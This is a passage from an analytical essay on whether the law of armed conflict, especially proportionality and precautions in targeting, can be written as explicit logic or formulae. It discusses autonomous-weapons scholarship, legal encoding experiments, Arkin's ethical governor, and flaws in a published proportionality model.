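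The comparison is fair in principle, but these writers report no experiment that makes it. Zając says that someone must verify empirically that each design can take precautions. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can match or exceed human compliance with IHL, but take no position on whether they outperform people. For decision-support software, the useful comparison would be between a planning staff with the software and an equally competent staff without it. Woodcock's objection that the law values the quality of a decision as well as its result would remain even if the staff with the software did better.

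### Whether a more objective law would be the same law

A paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, predicts that AI will make the law of targeting more objective. This could mean encoding the law or changing it, depending on what becomes more objective.

New facts might change what the law requires of an officer, even though the rule stays the same. Under the *Galić* test, an officer must make reasonable use of the available information. If better sensors show that families have moved into a cellar, an officer who ignores them breaches a duty that already existed. Johansen expects that the law will arguably require more awareness from commanders as their weapons become more precise.

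If two officers reach the same verdict because the same program gave it to both, the program has removed the "fairly broad margin of judgement" that the Commentary recognises. That turns a standard into something closer to a fixed rule, like a speed limit. A state is free to bind its own forces with limits stricter than the treaty. But if the programmed limit allows more harm than a reasonable commander would accept, the program consistently applies a looser rule without making the law more objective, and the consistency may make the error harder to notice.

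Some lawyers favour changing the law. Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, proposes that weapons using machine learning should meet the standard of the "best application possible" rather than the best that is humanly possible. He quotes Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on human beings as a product of its history and thinks the reasonable commander standard could adapt to autonomous weapons. These proposals concern what the law should become, so they are not evidence that a program can encode the existing standard.

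Jensen's standard is also difficult to apply to the word "excessive". Analysts can count the dead after a strike and see which program best predicted the number, but there is no comparable measure of excessiveness. Without the reasonable commander as a benchmark, someone would need another way to decide which application of the rule was best.

### Whom the law addresses

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that IHL "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment". A rifle cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, so the person who fires it must make the distinction. Wood thinks the same holds for an autonomous weapon, which in his view executes a process that a person started and does not itself act. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes excavators for tanks may be lawful in a place with no excavators and unlawful beside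 a building site.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, and there are offices next door. He supposes, for illustration, that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognises uniforms very reliably but weapons less so, and it would probably kill three to five civilians by mistaking a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker must normally use the drone, since it would achieve the same result with fewer civilian deaths.

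One might object that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone aims at the cleaner. Wood replies that any breach must be traceable to a person's choice, and that the person who sent the drone directed it at the command centre, just as they would have directed the bomb. This reply works only if the whole mission counts as one attack. If every shot is a separate attack, someone must do everything feasible to verify that each person in the drone's sights is a lawful target. The only person who could do so made the last decision before the drone entered the building.

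The example also assumes that someone has already made the difficult judgement. Someone has decided that twenty deaths would not be excessive, and someone knows how often the drone confuses mops with rifles. Given that decision and that error rate, the drone indeed does not need to judge.

The law also regulates weapons themselves. Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. States party to the Protocol must also review new weapons before using them. What a machine can recognise is therefore a legal question as well as a technical one. Elliot Winter examined it in a 2020 article on whether autonomous weapons are compatible with distinction. Wood cites the article to support his claim that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. He accepts that such abilities determine where a commander may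 use a weapon, but denies that a weapon without them is unlawful everywhere.

Johansen agrees with Wood that the duty to obey the law falls on the person who uses the machine. She notes that nothing in the law requires a human being to carry out an attack, and that dogs or dolphins could do it. But she holds that machines cannot replace the commander's assessment, because applying words such as "excessive" and "advantage" requires human reasonableness somewhere in the process. She thinks advanced weapons make the commander's task more demanding, since the commander must know when to reassess an attack and when to intervene.

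Jensen, by contrast, thinks that Article 57 of the Protocol prescribes an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He considers even the choice between similar targets under Article 57(3) a matter of judgement, but would allow a weapon to make that choice if it could do so correctly. Responsibility would still rest with the commanders who deploy the weapon and with those who develop, review and approve it.

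The disagreement is about whether "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do the assessing or only ensure that it is done. The wording of Article 57 gives some support to both readings. Commanders have always verified targets through other people and through instruments, so a duty to do everything feasible to verify fits Jensen's interpretation. But the proportionality clause requires the same people to refrain from *deciding* to launch an excessive attack, and they could hardly do that deliberately without some view of their own about whether the harm is excessive. States have not settled the matter. According to Jensen, Greece and Germany support the view that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets, while the United Kingdom prefers to look for control across a weapon's whole life, from development to use.

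### Judging before the weapon leaves

If a person must judge but the weapon acts later, the person has to judge in advance. Zając therefore asks whether people can assess proportionality for machines ahead of time, instead of whether machines can assess it themselves. He offers three ways for people to do this.

In the simplest method, commanders send autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. He thinks this covers most naval targets, almost all targets in the air, and some deserts, jungles and fortified zones. Alternatively, a commander can decide how much incidental harm would be excessive for a particular target and give the weapon that limit. The weapon then estimates the harm on arrival and strikes only if the estimate is within the limit. His last method, for conventional wars of attrition, assigns an acceptable level of incidental harm to each type of military hardware.

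The limit for a particular target is the most instructive case, because the machine applies a judgement that a person has already made. Suppose a commander decides at noon that destroying a bridge would justify up to four civilian deaths, because an enemy column will cross it that evening. By five o'clock the column has taken another route. The weapon correctly estimates three deaths and strikes, although the commander's reason for accepting those deaths no longer applies. Zając sees this risk and requires the value of the target to be known and stable for as long as the authorisation lasts. He adds that a human pilot who had lost radio contact would act on the same outdated orders.

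A harm limit also covers only part of the law, because a strike that stays within it can still breach the duty to minimise harm. The price-tag method is even cruder, because it attaches the limit to a type of equipment, and two identical tanks can differ greatly in military value, as Zając's own example of the tank on the offensive's main road shows.

### Permission to strike

Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons obey every rule of IHL, because the law permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. They retell a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. He was entitled to shoot but did not. An autonomous weapon would remove that freedom to refrain at the last moment.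 It might also use all the force the law allows against every target it found.

The point matters for encoding as well as for autonomous weapons, because even a perfect encoding of IHL could establish only that an attack is permitted. A system that goes from "permitted" to "strike" adds an instruction that is not in the law. For example, an army might have a thousand lawful targets in a city and good reasons to attack only forty of them.

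Wood could reply that the person who deploys the weapon has already made the choice, and can program it to hold back more often than the law requires. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that weapons that could imitate human restraint would weaken their argument, although such restraint would follow a script. They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh their objection. They find no explicit rule in IHL that requires human control. They see more support for such a rule in human rights law, but are unsure whether states would accept it.

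Awkwardly, their objection also applies to much ordinary artillery, because a gunner who shells a position beyond the horizon will never see anyone holding up his trousers. The objection would not apply to such artillery if what matters is that a person chose the particular target shortly before firing.

### When the software helps to form the judgement

A rifle is used after a person has decided to attack, so Wood's comparison doesn't fit decision-support software, which is used before that decision. If the software classifies a warehouse as an ammunition store, estimates that a strike would cause little civilian harm, and ranks the target above others, it has supplied part of the judgement that Wood assumes a person has already made. The law binds the officer and not the software, but the officer is still working with the software's conclusions.

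How much the machine contributes to the judgement depends on the form of its output. If it estimates three deaths, the officer still has to weigh them. If it labels the harm "low", some of the weighing has already been done, because somebody decided how much harm counts as low. A ranked list of targets goes further, since it can combine the probability of success, which Johansen would give to the machine, with the importance of the target, which she reserves for the commander.

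Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their objection to these systems. They argue that even an officer who tends to defer to recommendations keeps the formal ability to reject one, and that deferring is still a choice. That may be enough to preserve the freedom to refrain, which is their purpose, but it does not satisfy Article 57. An officer who approves a strike without considering the people next door has not assessed the attack, even though the officer chose to approve it and could have refused.

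Jensen quotes the ICRC's stricter position that AI used in attacks, including in decision-support systems, must be designed and used in a way that enables combatants to make the judgements the law requires. On this approach, an approval button is not enough if the officer cannot find out the basis for the recommendation.

A case that Jensen takes from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof shows how far the reliance can spread. An F-16 pilot flies to a target that bad weather makes hard to see. The pilot has not gathered intelligence or analysed the law, but trusts the aircraft's computer, the bomb's guidance system and a targeting cell that reviewed the target with a lawyer. Ekelhof concludes that control in modern forces is spread over many people, and Jensen adds that this is normal and lawful. This is a good answer to anyone who expects the pilot to do all the judging. But the pilot's trust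 is reasonable because people in the cell examined the target. If they approved it mainly because their software rated the harm acceptable, and the software's designers assumed that the cell would do the weighing, then nobody has made the judgement the pilot relies on.

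## What happens when legal rules are written as explicit logic

Researchers have been writing legislation as computer code since the 1970s, mostly in civilian fields such as tax, citizenship and traffic. Usually a programmer writes explicit rules that list the conditions for a legal conclusion, and the computer checks whether those conditions are met. The results give some idea of how much of a legal rule a program can apply by itself and how much it leaves to people.

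### A citizenship law as a program

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student in a research group at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic. She took two months and had no help from a lawyer. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues ran part of the translation in Prolog, a programming language in which each statement gives a conclusion and the conditions for reaching it (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986).

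Section 1(1) of the Act grants citizenship by birth. Written as an if-then clause, and slightly simplified, it becomes:

A person *P* becomes a British citizen on date *D* if

- *P* was born in the United Kingdom on *D*, and
- *D* is no earlier than the day the Act came into force, and
- *P* has a parent who, on *D*, was a British citizen or had settled in the country.

The program works backwards from the conclusion. In one example, a user wants to know whether a boy called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program finds the rules under which he could be a citizen and prompts the user for the missing facts, such as where Peter was born and who his father is. The user can type "why" to see which rule a prompt belongs to, or "how" to see the steps behind the answer. Most of the prompts concern plain facts, but one requires the user to state whether Peter's father had the right of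 abode under the Immigration Act 1971, which is a legal conclusion under a different statute.

The Act also contains phrases that call for judgement, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". Sergot and colleagues left these undefined. The program treats such a phrase as satisfied and attaches it to the answer as a condition, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The user then has to judge Peter's character. The team handled ministerial discretion similarly. Where the Secretary of State may relax a time limit, they wrote one rule for the normal limit and another that applies only if the minister has decided to relax it.

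This approach suits the Nationality Act because the Act's vague phrases appear only in its lowest-level details. Deciding who is a citizen mostly involves checking dates, places and parents, which the program does. In the proportionality rule, the test itself depends on a vague word, "excessive". A program built the same way would only restate the rule commanders already know, that an attack is proportionate if the expected harm is not excessive.

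The statute was also unusually convenient because it was largely self-contained and, in 1983, no court decisions had yet complicated it. Even so, Sadri had to keep revising earlier rules as she reached later sections. She had first written "*z* is a parent of *x*", but another section lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry, which can change who legally counts as the father, so she had to add a date to every rule that mentioned a parent. Sergot and colleagues concluded that programmers can prove that a program follows from its logical rules, but have no equally rigorous way to prove that the rules match the statute.

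### Rules that yield to exceptions

Section 1(2) of the Act treats a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A program that applies this section has to draw a conclusion from the absence of information. If someone later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, it has to withdraw that conclusion. Sergot and colleagues found nothing in the Act about what should happen then.

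In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added. Defeasible logic, which the philosopher Donald Nute developed in the 1980s, allows new facts to overturn a conclusion. It ranks some rules above others, and a rule's conclusion stands only if no stronger applicable rule defeats it.

The protection of hospitals works like this. Under Article 13 of Additional Protocol I, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning has gone unheeded. Small arms that staff have taken from wounded patients and not yet handed in do not count as such an act. An encoder might write four rules:

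1. A hospital is protected from attack.
2. A hospital is not protected if someone uses it for harmful acts and has ignored a warning to stop.
3. Rifles stored in a hospital are evidence that someone uses it for harmful acts.
4. Rifles that staff have just taken from the wounded are not evidence of this.

Rule 2 overrides rule 1, and rule 4 overrides rule 3. Suppose analysts report rifles in a hospital whose staff have not responded to a warning. Rule 3 leads to a finding of harmful acts, and rule 2 then removes the hospital's protection. An hour later, a medic reports that the rifles belonged to patients. Rule 4 now overrides rule 3, so rule 2 no longer applies and the hospital is protected again.

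Defeasible logic therefore handles much legal reasoning well, because so much law consists of general rules with exceptions. But it applies only the exceptions that someone has listed. The encoder also added Rule 3, which is not in the treaty, as a rule of thumb, and a different encoder might have required stronger evidence.

The program's behaviour in the hour before the medic's report is more worrying. It had no information about where the rifles came from and proceeded as if the exception did not apply. Sergot and colleagues often relied on the same convention, called the closed-world assumption, under which a program treats anything it cannot establish as false. They thought this reasonable where a statute lists every way of satisfying a condition. In targeting, a program using this assumption would conclude that no family is in the cellar because its database has no record of one.

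Encoders can reverse the default by writing the Protocol's presumption of civilian status in the same form as the rule on abandoned babies, so that a person counts as a civilian unless shown otherwise. Someone must still decide how much evidence that requires.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested whether a law with no vague words is easier to encode. They asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. Each programmer worked alone and wrote a program that compared a car's recorded speed on an hour-long commute with the limits along the road and issued mock tickets.

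According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point who had two weeks for the task. The speed data came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent, and gave a third a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had reviewed.

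*Strict-ish liability?*, a post about the experiment on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. If a car's computer recorded its speed once a second, a driver who spent a minute over the limit could receive sixty tickets from one program and none from another. The reviewed specification reduced but did not eliminate the differences in the group that used it.

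The students disagreed about what legally counted as an offence, although they all had the same numbers and comparing a speed with a limit is easy. Each programmer had to decide whether a stretch of continuous speeding was one violation or many, whether its length made it worse, and whether to allow a margin. Hills pushed the car over the limit even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly to it. Police officers with speed guns seldom have to settle such questions, because they take few readings and can ignore a small excess. Hartzog told Ars Technica that designers of an automated system have to predict the different circumstances before it goes into use.

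The counting problem also arises in the law of targeting, where lawyers disagree about whether the shots Wood's drone fires inside the command centre count as one attack or many. A programmer who defines a record called "attack" has to choose an answer, perhaps without noticing the disagreement.

In a later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would enforce them with leniency and discretion. They recommend that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement keep human intervention, with its inefficiency, at another. This applies only partly to war. Few people would want a planner to be lenient about the ban on attacking civilians, but the recommendation better fits an attacker's freedom to spare a lawful target.

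Baseball provides a recent parallel. A pitch that the batter does not swing at counts as a strike if it passes through a zone over home plate. The rule book sets the top and bottom of this zone by parts of the batter's body. Major League Baseball's automated system instead uses fixed percentages of the player's height, which are easier to apply consistently. *Inside Baseball* (2026) identifies this kind of deliberate gap between a clear rule and its technological enforcement. The percentages may well be a good choice, but they define a different zone from the one in the rule book.

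### Whether legal training helps

The West Point students had no legal training, so perhaps lawyers would have agreed more. In *Encoding Legislation* (2023), Alice Witt, Anna Huggins, Guido Governatori and Joshua Buckley examined this by asking people with legal training to independently convert the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into executable code. They measured agreement by how similar the resulting rules were.

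The similarity rose significantly when the researchers checked the code, partly by hand and partly with software, against the conventions of the programming language. So some of the original disagreement was about how to write code rather than copyright. For example, if one coder treats "published in Australia" as a single condition and another splits it into "published" and "in Australia", their rules look different but produce the same results.

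Similarity between coders' rules is an imperfect measure of agreement about the law. Rules that look different can give identical verdicts, and coders who misread a statute in the same way can write identical rules. Witt and colleagues therefore recommended a further stage, called legal alignment, to bring the code closer to the meaning that courts would give the statute.

Checking the code left several interpretive difficulties unresolved. One was ambiguous sentence structure, a problem that Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I also raises. Grammatically, its phrase "in the circumstances ruling at the time" applies only to the condition about a definite advantage. But the other condition, an object's contribution to military action, also changes from day to day, so an encoder has to decide whether to attach a time to both. Participants also had trouble with provisions that depend on other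 parts of the same statute or on other texts. For example, encoding the ban on disproportionate attacks requires the definition of "attacks" in Article 49, which covers acts of violence in defence as well as offence.

Lawyers can settle many such points before anyone uses the program. Witt and colleagues thought that other difficulties could not be resolved in advance, including factual indeterminacy, where the answer depends on facts that nobody has yet. This is normal in targeting, where the feasibility of a warning or the importance of a road to the next offensive depends on the fighting on a particular day. Legal training does not supply those facts.

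### Language models as translators

Translating a statute by hand is slow, and researchers have begun using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to do it. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tests whether such models can faithfully turn legal reasoning into code. In one experiment, models wrote Python code for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Much of the code failed at first, so the researchers returned it with the error message to the model that had written it, then ran any repaired code to obtain a classification.

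Anthropic's model Claude still classified 25.5 per cent of the cases wrongly, even though none of its responses counted as invalid. Invalid responses were those with missing code, unreadable output or code that contradicted its own premises. An army that checked only that generated code ran would therefore have missed all of these errors.

*Know Your Limits* attributes Claude's clean code to greater exposure to this style of programming, and suggests that more exposure to the formal language could reduce errors significantly. The error rate comes from one model and one code format, and newer models may do much better. There is also no human error rate to compare it with, though the copyright study suggests that people would make mistakes too. A more lasting difficulty is that researchers needed correct answers to calculate an error rate, and the treaty supplies none for the word "excessive".

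### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known attempt to write the law of war as explicit logic. Between 2007 and 2009, with funding from the US Army, he designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, a separate component that checks each proposed use of lethal force before the robot can carry it out. He named it after the governor on a steam engine, which stops the engine from running too fast.

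Schieman (2024) recounts in *LAWS and the Law* that Arkin thought such robots only had to behave better than real soldiers, not perfectly. He cited a US Army survey of soldiers back from Iraq, some of whom tolerated abuse and torture.

The governor stores its rules as constraints of two types. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when its members may use force. Obligations are orders to engage certain targets. If *F* is the set of active prohibitions and *O* the set of active obligations, the governor permits an action *a* only if

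- *a* violates no prohibition in *F*, and
- at least one obligation in *O* requires *a*.

In every other case the robot does not fire, so a gap in the list of obligations leads to restraint. A gap in the prohibitions is more dangerous, because the governor will permit an attack that an order requires and no listed prohibition excludes. The obligations have to come from commanders, because IHL never requires an attack.

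Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in computer simulations. One scene resembled a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when American forces saw a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and did not fire. In the simulation, an armed drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery. The governor matched their position to a ban on attacking such places and withheld permission to fire.

The prototype received the hardest facts as inputs. The simulation labelled the people as enemy fighters and the ground as a cemetery, and the prototype's operators supplied the military importance of each target. Arkin acknowledged that reliable target recognition was an unsolved problem. He proposed using the robots for narrow tasks in full-scale war, with few civilians present and human soldiers alongside.

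To assess proportionality, the governor searched the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with as little incidental harm as possible. It refused permission if even the best option exceeded the harm allowed for a target of that importance. The search mainly served the duty to minimise harm. People had already made the proportionality judgement when they set the numerical limits on harm.

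Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, centred his reply on this distinction. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), he separated the "easy" proportionality problem of choosing and aiming a weapon to limit harm from the "hard" one of deciding whether using force is justified at all in the circumstances. Sharkey thought software could help with the easy problem, but that the hard one needed an experienced human commander. He also objected that the governor depended on sensing systems that nobody had yet built.

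The objection about sensors, which Arkin accepted for his own time, did not challenge the logic of the governor, and it has weakened as machine vision has improved. Those improvements have done less to weaken Sharkey's related point about definitions. The Protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighter, so a civilian has no distinguishing feature for a sensor to detect. Sharkey gave the example of children forced to carry empty rifles. Even if a camera identifies the rifles perfectly, the program still needs a rule for what carrying one implies about a person's status.

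Sharkey also mentioned insurgents burying their dead, a case close to the one in the drone simulation. The governor held fire there because of the location, whereas an officer might have done so out of respect for the funeral. If the same mourners had gathered in an open field, the ban on attacking cemeteries would not have applied, but the officer would still have had the same reason to hold fire. In fairness to Arkin, IHL does not generally protect fighters merely because they are at a funeral, so in the field the program might have been following the law more closely than the officer.

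Schieman, who teaches at West Point, explains why such gaps are hard to close. Computer commands are concrete. When a condition occurs, a particular action follows. Legal rules are more abstract, and each can govern many situations that its text does not describe. Most soldiers understand the differences between kinds of rules without being able to state them, but an engineer has to represent those differences explicitly. Schieman thinks the problem may be soluble, but he treats this as an empirical question and warns against underestimating the work.

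### Where the judgement goes

Explicit logic for air strikes would preserve the structure of the law, with distinction, precautions and proportionality as separate conditions that must all be met. A program can enforce these conditions without tiring. It can block a plan until someone has verified the target, check the plan against a map of hospitals and dams, restore a house's civilian status when troops are reported to have left, and send the file to an officer of the required rank. Tired staff neglect such steps, and an error in any of them can kill people.

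The difficulty lies in the predicates, the terms that a logical rule treats as true or false. A computer can evaluate "within 500 metres of a hospital" from a map. "Military objective" is harder, but the treaty breaks it down into an effective contribution and a definite advantage, and analysts can gather evidence for each. The treaty does not break down "excessive", so the programmer must either supply a definition or have the program prompt a person for the answer.

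If the program prompts a person for the judgement, the decision stays with someone who knows the attack and can be held accountable for it. The code is then a checklist, and it can meet the strictest test of faithful encoding, provided that the person actually makes the assessment. If the programmer instead supplies a definition, such as a maximum number of deaths, the program can run without human input, but someone has then made the judgement months earlier, for attacks they could not foresee.

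The list of exceptions and the programmer's reading of the text move judgement in the same way, but are easier to overlook. An officer sees an on-screen prompt about excessive harm, but is unlikely to see that the programmer counted six shots as one attack or left out an exception because it seemed improbable. Sergot and colleagues kept their code close to the wording of the Act partly so that people could check one against the other. A targeting program would also need to stay close to the wording of the law, and each interpretation would need a lawyer's signature and a date for its next review.

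Such a program would also produce a record in which every condition is marked "true". For the conditions that people filled in, the record shows only that somebody entered the word. An investigator who wanted to know whether an officer had assessed the harm in good faith would need the officer's reasons, which a true-or-false field cannot record.

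## What happens when proportionality is written as a formula

A program that prompts an officer to say whether the expected harm is excessive leaves the hardest judgement to the officer. To make that judgement itself, a program needs numbers for civilian harm and military advantage and a formula for comparing them. The lawyers Schmitt and Schauss had already written formulae, but only to show how the variables in a targeting decision depend on one another, and they warned that the formulae did not reduce the decision to mechanical calculation. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) wrote formulae for a computer to run.

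The proposed design is meant to keep an AI-controlled device within the limits of IHL. A commander could delegate all the legal tests to the device or only one of them, for example by letting a drone choose the least harmful way to strike. The commander remains responsible either way. The proposal is a design rather than a working system. It assumes that one component can list the possible attacks and another can exclude unlawful targets, and it focuses on the steps that follow.

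### Turning a strike into two numbers

The calculation starts with a list of possible attacks, each a combination of target, weapon, ammunition and method of delivery. For each attack, the system predicts the possible results and how likely each one is. A value function, which Zurek and colleagues call Φ, then gives each result a number for how far it satisfies a particular value.

The model has two main values, military advantage and "Civilians", which covers the lives, health, well-being, possessions and infrastructure of civilians. Zurek and colleagues describe the "Civilians" value as inversely proportional to incidental harm, so its score rises as harm falls.

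Because nobody knows in advance which result will occur, the system averages the scores and gives likelier results more weight. If *v*(*r*) is the score of result *r* and *P*(*r*) is its probability, the expected value of an attack is

Σ *P*(*r*) × *v*(*r*),

where Σ means the sum over all the results considered. Suppose a strike has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a radar, which scores 10 for military advantage, and a 30 per cent chance of only damaging it, which scores 4. Its expected advantage is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2.

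The system considers only results whose probability exceeds a threshold *t*, which represents a reasonable chance of occurring. The choice of *t* can change the legal answer, even though it looks like a technical setting. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a strike ignites a fuel depot and kills 200 people. That result adds 0.02 × 200 = 4 deaths to the expected harm, but if *t* is 5 per cent, the system ignores it. An engineer could also accidentally exclude a fairly likely result by splitting it into more detailed ones that each fall below the threshold.

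Each main value combines narrower ones. Military advantage, for example, includes ground gained and disruption of the enemy's activity. This part of the model builds on earlier work, including a weighing model for decision-support systems by Zurek, Woodcock and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law*. Taylor Woodcock considers software that recommends a verdict on proportionality unfit for purpose. The paper discusses whether such a model is explainable and how it relates to the reasonable commander standard.

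Combining the narrower values requires further choices. Capturing a hill gains ground and may also disrupt the enemy's activity, so adding a score for ground to a score for disruption can count the same benefit twice. For civilian harm, somebody has to decide how many destroyed homes count as much as one death.

### Five tests

The system next applies five tests to each attack. Let *adv* be the attack's expected military advantage and *civ* its expected civilian value. Slightly simplified, an attack passes

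1. the Article 57(3) test if no other attack has the same *adv* and a higher *civ*;
2. the proportionality test if *adv* ≤ *p* × *civ*, where *p* is a number called the proportionality coefficient;
3. the minimisation test if no other attack has a higher *adv* × *civ*;
4. the goals test if it reaches every minimum score the commander has set, for instance for advantage or for ground gained;
5. the treaty test if it involves no weapon, and no use of a weapon, that a treaty forbids.

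An attack is available only if it passes all five tests. If several attacks pass, the system ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, then according to Zurek and colleagues, no attack could both meet the commander's goals and comply with IHL.

Requiring an attack to pass every test matches the structure of the law, under which a proportionate attack may still breach another duty. But the minimisation test normally leaves only the attack with the highest product, so the final ranking matters only when attacks tie.

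The product makes sense if civilian value is 1 divided by harm. It then equals advantage divided by harm, so the highest-ranked attack is the one with the most advantage per unit of harm, which may not be the least harmful. For example, an attack with an advantage of 40 and a harm of 8 has a product of 5. It ranks above an attack with an advantage of 12 and a harm of 3, which has a product of 4, even if an advantage of 12 is all the commander needs.

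### Three attacks and no lawful choice

To see how the tests interact, suppose planners can choose between attacks A, B and C, and the commander requires an advantage of at least 5. The scores are arbitrary, but harm can be thought of as expected deaths.

| Attack | Advantage | Harm | Product if *civ* = 1/harm | Product if *civ* = 10 − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| B | 9.9 | 2 | 4.95 | 79.2 |
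| C | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 28.5 |

If civilian value is defined as 1/harm, attack C has the highest product, so it is the only one that passes the minimisation test. But its advantage of 3 falls short of the commander's goal. A and B reach the goal but fail the minimisation test because C's product is higher. The system would therefore report that no attack could meet both the commander's goal and the legal requirement.

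The treaty leads to a different answer because it requires *feasible* precautions, and a small attack that does not achieve the purpose is not a feasible substitute for one that does. In a 2022 position paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, the same three researchers, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, accept that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage. B achieves almost everything A does with two-fifths of the harm, so B is lawful unless a harm of 2 is excessive. The minimisation test would have selected B if C had not been on the list, so in this model an attack that nobody would want to carry out can rule out a good one.

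An engineer could fix this by applying the goals test first and minimising harm only among the attacks that pass it. The system would then choose B, but the commander's goal would have more influence over the result. If the commander set the goal at 9.95, only A would meet it, and A would pass the minimisation test because there would be no other attack to compare it with. A reasonable commander would not accept more than double the harm for an extra tenth of a point, but the system would treat the goal as given.

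If civilian value is defined as 10 minus harm, B has the highest product and meets the goal without any repair. People might well produce a scale like this if asked to rate the outcome for civilians from 0 to 10. Only the value function has changed; the attacks and tests are the same as before. The result differs because the two functions value small reductions in harm differently. Cutting harm from 2 to 0.5 makes 1/harm four times as large but raises 10 minus harm by less than a fifth. A change of units would not have this effect, because doubling every civilian score would double every product and leave the order unchanged.

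The two functions also treat uncertainty differently. If one strike will certainly kill two people and another is equally likely to kill one or nine, the uncertain strike has the higher expected death toll, at five. The first function still ranks the uncertain strike higher, because the average of 1/1 and 1/9 is about 0.56, while the certain strike scores 0.5. The second function ranks the certain strike higher, with a score of 8 against 5.

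Taken literally, 1/harm also fails for an attack that harms nobody, because it divides by zero. Kwik and colleagues would avoid this by skipping the proportionality and minimisation tests where civilian harm is not a factor, but the formula would still give too much weight to very small risks. For example, reducing expected deaths from 0.1 to 0.01 would outweigh losing almost nine-tenths of the military advantage.

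The Article 57(3) test has a simpler fault. A passes it because 10 does not equal 9.9, but the treaty refers to a "similar" advantage, not an identical one, so it requires B if A and B are strikes on different objectives. The full system would still reject A, because A fails the minimisation test. But Zurek and colleagues allow a commander to delegate a single test, and a commander who delegated only this one would not learn that A was the wrong choice.

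Kwik and colleagues had used a sign for "approximately equal", which is closer to the treaty. Under their rule, the system selects the first of two attacks if the advantages are similar and the first does less harm, and otherwise selects the second. Followed literally, the rule would select the second even if that attack offered far less advantage and did far more harm.

Even a well-written rule must specify how close two advantage scores have to be to count as similar. Suppose the limit is half a point. Under the rule, the planner must pass over an attack with an advantage of 10 for a less harmful one at 9.5, and then pass over that one for a still less harmful one at 9. The planner ends up choosing the attack at 9 over the one at 10, although the rule does not treat those two scores as similar.

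### A proportionality test that runs backwards

As printed in the 2023 article, the proportionality test has a more serious fault, which is that an attack can fail because its military advantage increases. Attack A has a civilian value of 1/5. If *p* is 60, the right-hand side of the inequality is 60 × 1/5 = 12, so A passes with its advantage of 10. If new intelligence then shows that the target is twice as valuable and the civilian harm would be the same, the advantage rises to 20, which is more than 12, and A fails.

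So a greater military advantage makes the attack harder to justify, which reverses the rule in Article 51(5)(b). An attack with no advantage would pass this test however many civilians it killed, since zero is less than any positive number, though the commander's goals might still rule it out.

This is almost certainly a slip in the notation and not a mistake about the law. The article's own explanation in words is correct, since it treats as illegal an attack whose harm is excessively high for its advantage. The 2022 paper also has the formula the right way round, with an attack legal if

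harm / *adv* ≤ *p*.

If civilian value is 1/harm, the same condition in the later article's terms is *adv* × *civ* ≥ 1/*p*. In the table, the ratio of harm to advantage is 0.5 for attack A, about 0.2 for B and about 0.17 for C. When *p* is 0.3, only B and C are proportionate.

The slip matters for anyone who writes software from the article, because code containing it would run without an error message. Testers could look for such faults without knowing the right value of *p*. Raising the advantage alone should never make a lawful attack unlawful, and raising the harm alone should never make an unlawful attack lawful. Removing an attack that misses the commander's goal should not change whether another attack is lawful. The printed proportionality test fails the advantage check, and the combined tests fail the removal check when civilian value is 1/harm.

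A formula could pass all these checks and still permit far too much harm, because the checks test only which way the verdict moves.

### Who chooses the numbers

Zurek and colleagues give *p* no value and do not say who should set it. Nobody could choose it sensibly without knowing how the system scores advantage. If engineers score advantage out of 100 instead of 10, *p* has to fall to a tenth of its previous value to give the same results. A minister who approved *p* and left the scales to a contractor would not know how much harm the system allowed.

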